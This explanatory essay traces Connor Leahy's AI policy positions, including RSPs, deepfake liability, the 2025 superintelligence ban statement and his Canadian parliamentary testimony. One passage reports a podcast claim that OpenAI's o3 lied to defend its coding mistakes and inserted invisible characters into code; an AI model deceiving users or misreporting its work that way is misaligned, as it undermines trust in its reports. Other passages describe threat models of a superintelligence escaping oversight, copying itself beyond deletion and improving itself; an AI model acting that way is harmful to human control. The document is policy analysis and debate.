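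Leahy and Gabe had guessed Christiano's ideal correctly but misjudged what followed from it, since he could state it openly and still promote RSPs. Their remaining point was about emphasis, and Joe Collman made it better in a comment on Christiano's post. Collman wanted everyone with influence over policy to know that many experts considered a well-designed pause ideal and doubted only whether it was achievable. If the documents promoting RSPs did not mention this, policymakers would never learn it, even if nobody lied.

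In defense of RSPs, *RSPs are pauses done right* welcomed the campaign for a pause but said it lacked "any sort of coherent policy position". That was a fair description of the six-month letter but less fair to Leahy's circle. That same month, Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, rejected voluntary commitments and proposed a worldwide limit on the computing power used to train any AI system, along with a multinational AGI consortium and compulsory safety evaluations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI 35 responsible scaling policies*, thought RSPs might either lay the groundwork for something adequate or become an excuse for rapid and dangerous scaling.

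### Deepfakes first

Three months after the essay, Leahy went to Davos for an event on the fringe of the World Economic Forum, with a campaign that looked a lot like the compromises he had condemned. He wanted governments to start with deepfakes, which are AI-generated fakes of real people. People were making sexual deepfakes of women and girls without their consent on a massive scale. Almost everyone agreed that deepfakes were bad, and Leahy told TIME that action against them was "a very politically popular position".

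The proposal would make anyone who developed, distributed or hosted a system that could produce deepfakes liable for the harm, along with the person who used it. Leahy compared this to the law on child sexual abuse material, which punishes producers, distributors and hosts as well as consumers. The authorities would not have to catch every offender, because the risk of liability alone would change a developer's decision to post a new tool online. He thought that if politicians could learn to handle deepfakes, they might have a chance of handling AGI.

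Leahy chose a popular measure over the one he most wanted, but he did not break his own rule, because he was open about what he wanted. In the same interview he said that AI could end the human species and asked for a moratorium on the largest training runs, through an international limit on computing power much like the one his colleagues had proposed. He described both measures as "first steps". The same defence applies to Christiano, who had also stated his ideal publicly before arguing for something more achievable.

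Liability can deter a developer who expects to be around to pay damages, but nobody can collect them after human extinction. This is presumably why Leahy wanted a fixed limit on computing power for AGI as well as the threat of a lawsuit. A deepfake law might be a useful first step if it got politicians used to holding developers responsible, but it might also let them feel that they had dealt with AI. Leahy told TIME that he was worried about laws with "symbolic value" that did nothing.

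## Why did Leahy back a ban on superintelligence in 2025?

Leahy backed the superintelligence statement because he thought nobody knew how to control a superintelligence and it would be too late to act once one existed. So he believed every country had to ban it before anyone built one. In a post on X in October 2025, he called the text "an extremely clear statement" and praised the range of people who had signed it.

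According to Mowshowitz, the first signatories listed on the 2025 statement included Hinton and Bengio, but also Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. In 2023 Leahy had argued that politicians would act only when they and the public each knew that the other saw the danger. The organisers of the 2025 statement similarly wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures opposed a rush to superintelligence. Scientists' names alone would not be enough for a politician, who also needs to know that supporting a ban does not mean siding with the other party.

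### Why not wait and see?

On 1 December 2025 Leahy testified to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics with Gabriel Alfour, Conjecture's chief technology officer. Leahy defined superintelligence as AI that is more competent than all humans at all relevant tasks and "capable of acting beyond human oversight and control" (*Evidence*, 2025). The statement's definition does not include the second part. The difference matters because Leahy went on to say that superintelligence would bring no benefits, whoever built it, which is almost true by definition if nobody controls the system. Someone who expects developers to learn to control it would say that Leahy had assumed the point in dispute.

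He did offer evidence that they could not control it yet. He quoted Amodei's remark that we perhaps "understand 3% of how they work", and thought even that a little high. *The AI Doomers* (2025), a November episode of the podcast The Last Invention with Leahy and Nate Soares, includes a more everyday example. One of them, probably Leahy, said that o3, an OpenAI model he used for programming, was very good at it but sometimes lied to defend its mistakes and put invisible characters in his code. He thought this was probably harmless, but nobody had told the model to do it.

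Such quirks show that developers cannot fully predict their models, though they may learn to. Leahy told Canadian senators in April 2026 that generations of great scientists could make a lot of progress (Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications, *Evidence*, 2026). He wanted AI companies to work in the same order as the nuclear industry, where engineers write a detailed case for why a reactor design is safe and the regulator checks it before anyone may build the reactor. Nobody knows how to write such a case for a superintelligence, but Leahy thought that companies and universities would have a reason to find out if the law required one.

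This is also the best guide to what he might accept as "broad scientific consensus", the statement's first condition. He had made a longer case in *The Compendium*, a 2024 document he co-wrote. He discussed it in a Future of Life Institute Podcast episode, *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, which covered the need for a science of intelligence. If scientists must first develop that science, the ban would last a long time.

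Leahy told the House of Commons committee that people would quite likely not recognise the first superintelligence until it was too late, since companies already discover abilities in their models long after building them. He said it would probably be a computer file that could spread and that nobody could be sure of deleting. He also worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. Once an AI was good enough to start this process, he said, "it might already be too late".

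A committee member asked Leahy about a more modest plan. A week earlier, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had testified that a global shutdown was not politically feasible, and that countries should build an "off-switch" so that they could stop later. Leahy saw value in this, mostly as a social and political measure. An employee of a large technology company had once told him that the company could not shut down all its servers, because no single person knew where they all were. But he thought countries could not rely on a switch they would use only after seeing a superintelligence.

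He returned to the subject in a German-language interview, Everlast AI's *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM* (2025). The interview is dated October 2025, but Leahy must have given it in 2026, because he talks about having closed Conjecture. He compared unplugging a superintelligence to unplugging Google, which has no single plug and has lawyers and guards to stop anyone who tries. He expected humanity to lose control when AI could do almost any office job better than a person, well before everyone died. He thought extinction might follow one year later or 20 years later.

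The interviewer asked whether an immediate halt would still help. Leahy first said there was perhaps a 30 or 40 percent chance that it was already too late, then lowered this to between 10 and 20 percent, and finally to about 10. He was plainly guessing, but in 2023 he had said only that the danger was not far off, without giving an estimate.

### A kind of system instead of a size

An inspector could roughly apply the pause letter's limit before a training run began by checking how much computing power the developer planned to use. A ban on superintelligence is harder to apply in advance because it depends on what a system can do, which its developers learn only after training it. If Leahy was right that they might not recognize a superintelligence even then, nobody could enforce the ban by waiting for a system to become one. The 2025 statement was therefore clearer than the pause letter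 about its goal but much less clear about when anyone would have to stop.

Leahy argued in 2023 that it is better to act too early than too late. That argument gave little support to a six-month pause, which developers could simply wait out. It better supports a ban that lasts until there is evidence of safety, because developers then have to supply the evidence.

A long ban also does more harm if the danger is not real. *The Last Invention* asked its guests about the diseases that a superintelligence might cure. One of them, again probably Leahy, answered that everything has opportunity costs, and that a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, a figure he attributed to the companies' chief executives, was too high. That is reasonable if the figure is anywhere near right, since cures could still be found after a ban but not after extinction. But some patients would die during the ban, so someone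 who put the risk at 0.01 percent might reasonably refuse to wait.

For Mowshowitz, another advantage of the 2025 text was that it did not ask for an immediate pause. He had been glad in 2023 that the pause letter existed, but by 2025 he thought he had been wrong, because opponents had used it for years to mock anyone who warned about future AI, as though they had all wanted an immediate pause. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, still called the 2025 text a "Stop AI" letter.

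Leahy backed a ban on superintelligence in 2025, but he told the House of Commons committee that he did not want to halt all AI. He said he enjoyed many of the applications on the market and wanted to "continue forward into more powerful applications".

### More than the statement asked for

The statement does not specify who should act. Leahy recommended that the Canadian government publicly recognise superintelligence as a security threat that could cause human extinction, begin negotiating an international agreement to prohibit it, and prevent anyone from developing it in Canada. He said the agreement should also "restrict and monitor" precursors such as recursive self-improvement.

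Leahy's most important addition is the ban on precursors, because it solves the problem of noticing a superintelligence too late. It also makes the overall ban much stricter. Mowshowitz pointed out that the statement's loudest critics did not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecast a ban on it would hardly affect AI development in that time. A rule against AI that improves AI would affect development much sooner. When Leahy spoke to Everlast AI, OpenAI was planning to have an automated research intern that autumn. In 2023 Leahy and "Gabe" had wanted all progress towards AGI to stop. Leahy did not ask for a ban on AGI in his testimony, but his rule would at least restrict systems that can do the work of a top AI researcher, which is close to what most people mean by AGI.

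He also wanted to punish failed attempts, and told Everlast AI that even trying to build superintelligence should be illegal, as it is with an atomic bomb. In *The Last Invention*, one guest made almost the same point using homemade explosives as the example, and added that the companies would obey such a law because "nerds are cowards". This was probably Leahy, since he told the senators five months later that attempting to build superintelligence should be illegal. Soares probably made the request that lawmakers announce their support for an international treaty. The summary of *The Last Invention* attributes the call for an international ban to both men.

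Leahy wanted an international arrangement he called "trust but verify", in which each country would ban the development of superintelligence at home and let other countries check. The Americans would inspect the Chinese, for example, and the Europeans would inspect the Americans. He told the Senate committee that countries could impose sanctions on any state that refused, and should reserve a right to self-defence, as they would against weapons of mass destruction. Signing the statement did not commit anyone to these proposals, and some signatories would surely be alarmed by the one about self-defence.

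China had become more important to Leahy's argument. In early 2023 he had called it irrelevant. By 2025 he argued that a superintelligence built anywhere would affect everyone, so no country could win the race. If every government believed this, each would have a selfish reason to stay out of the race, and the agreement would be easy to keep. But governments may not believe it. Michael Barrett, a Conservative member of the House of Commons committee, asked what would happen if Russia or China stayed outside a treaty. Alfour answered that everyone would lose once a superintelligence existed, but conceded that countries were in a real race until then, because they gain a lot from stronger systems they can still control.

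Leahy opened his testimony with a more hopeful precedent. In 1987, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a nuclear arms treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every country eventually ratified the protocol. This shows that rivals can agree to ban something, but the chemicals were easier to give up. Scientists had already measured the damage, and industry could develop substitutes. Nobody has observed harm from superintelligence, and its developers say it will be the most valuable product ever made.

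Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, but Leahy acknowledged its limits. Uranium ore is bulky and centrifuges are hard to build and hide, which makes cheating harder. Data centres present some of the same difficulties, but software that people can freely copy does not. He admitted that export controls on software had not worked very well.

But he did not want to slow the construction of data centres. He told the senators that doing so would mainly push power outside the West. That concern is fair, but the stock of chips would keep growing during the ban, giving anyone who later broke it more to work with. Citing a DeepMind paper, Everlast AI's interviewer said that even if development stopped, the cost of a given level of AI ability would at least halve every year. Alfour called the precursors a "moving target" for the same reason. A limit on computing power that was safe in the first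 year of a treaty might therefore be too generous by the fifth.

### "Would not feel nice to sign"

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the statement counterproductive and silly. According to Mowshowitz, he argued that anyone who tried to turn it into a policy would end up with something that "would not feel nice to sign". Without global coordination, he argued, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, but coordination would require a world body with "essentially unchecked power", which he thought was worse. More generally, he told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group, that the world might lock itself into a bad arrangement and bring about the future it wanted to avoid.

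None of the direct replies that Mowshowitz collected came from Leahy. The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague statements of intent, arguing that people can first establish that they care about something and then work out a plan. Max Tegmark, whose institute had published the text, said campaigners were right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Mowshowitz thought Ball had left out other possibilities, and that people could oppose building superintelligence as soon as it becomes possible without endorsing a world government.

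Mowshowitz is right about the statement, which calls for a prohibition without choosing a method and leaves signatories free to reject any particular method later. This defence is less useful to Leahy, who needed a plan because he was asking governments to pass laws and sign treaties. His system of mutual inspection partly answers Ball, because countries that check each other do not need a single body above them all. But some of them would have to act against a country that cheated, and the right to self-defence that Leahy proposed could itself become a dangerous power.

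Under such a treaty, countries could cap the computing power used in a training run, track advanced chips, let inspectors check what the chips are doing, and ban research aimed at superintelligence. The cap would restore something like the measurable limit of 2023. The research ban would be the hardest part to enforce, since researchers can do much of the work with a few computers and no visible building site. No government has yet shown that it wants such a treaty.

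Ball had a narrower complaint about the "until proven safe" condition. He did not see how existing research could continue under it, and said he would have kept quiet if the text had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he had supposed that the organisers included the conditions to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would have kept quiet. He also doubted that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe, and thought the realistic standard was to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

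Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, objected that the statement applied the precautionary principle to computing. That principle requires people to show that something is safe before they do it. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both of the statement's conditions, and expected the ban to last more or less forever.

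Leahy would probably accept Thierer's description, at least for superintelligence. He told the House of Commons committee that nuclear power plants are safe and useful because of good regulation, which took experts decades to develop, and he cited social media as an example of what happens without it. Many supporters of nuclear power would reply that regulation also made reactors too expensive to build. The commenter's objection is strongest against the statement's second condition, strong public buy-in. A nuclear regulator can license a reactor that the public dislikes, but the statement would keep an unpopular superintelligence banned even if every scientist thought it safe.

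### From Conjecture to ControlAI

By 2026 Leahy had given up on solving the problem through his own company. He told Everlast AI that he closed Conjecture because billions were going to the big AI companies and almost nothing to safety research. He now saw superintelligence as a matter for governments and their security services, and he was still arguing for a ban in the Modern CTO Podcast's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*. He also signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. As ControlAI's US director, he told the Canadian senators that the main obstacle was that most lawmakers had never heard of the danger. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes how the organisation began briefing British parliamentarians in September 2024 and asking them to support a public statement. Leahy said that by April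 2026 more than 100 of them were calling for binding regulation.
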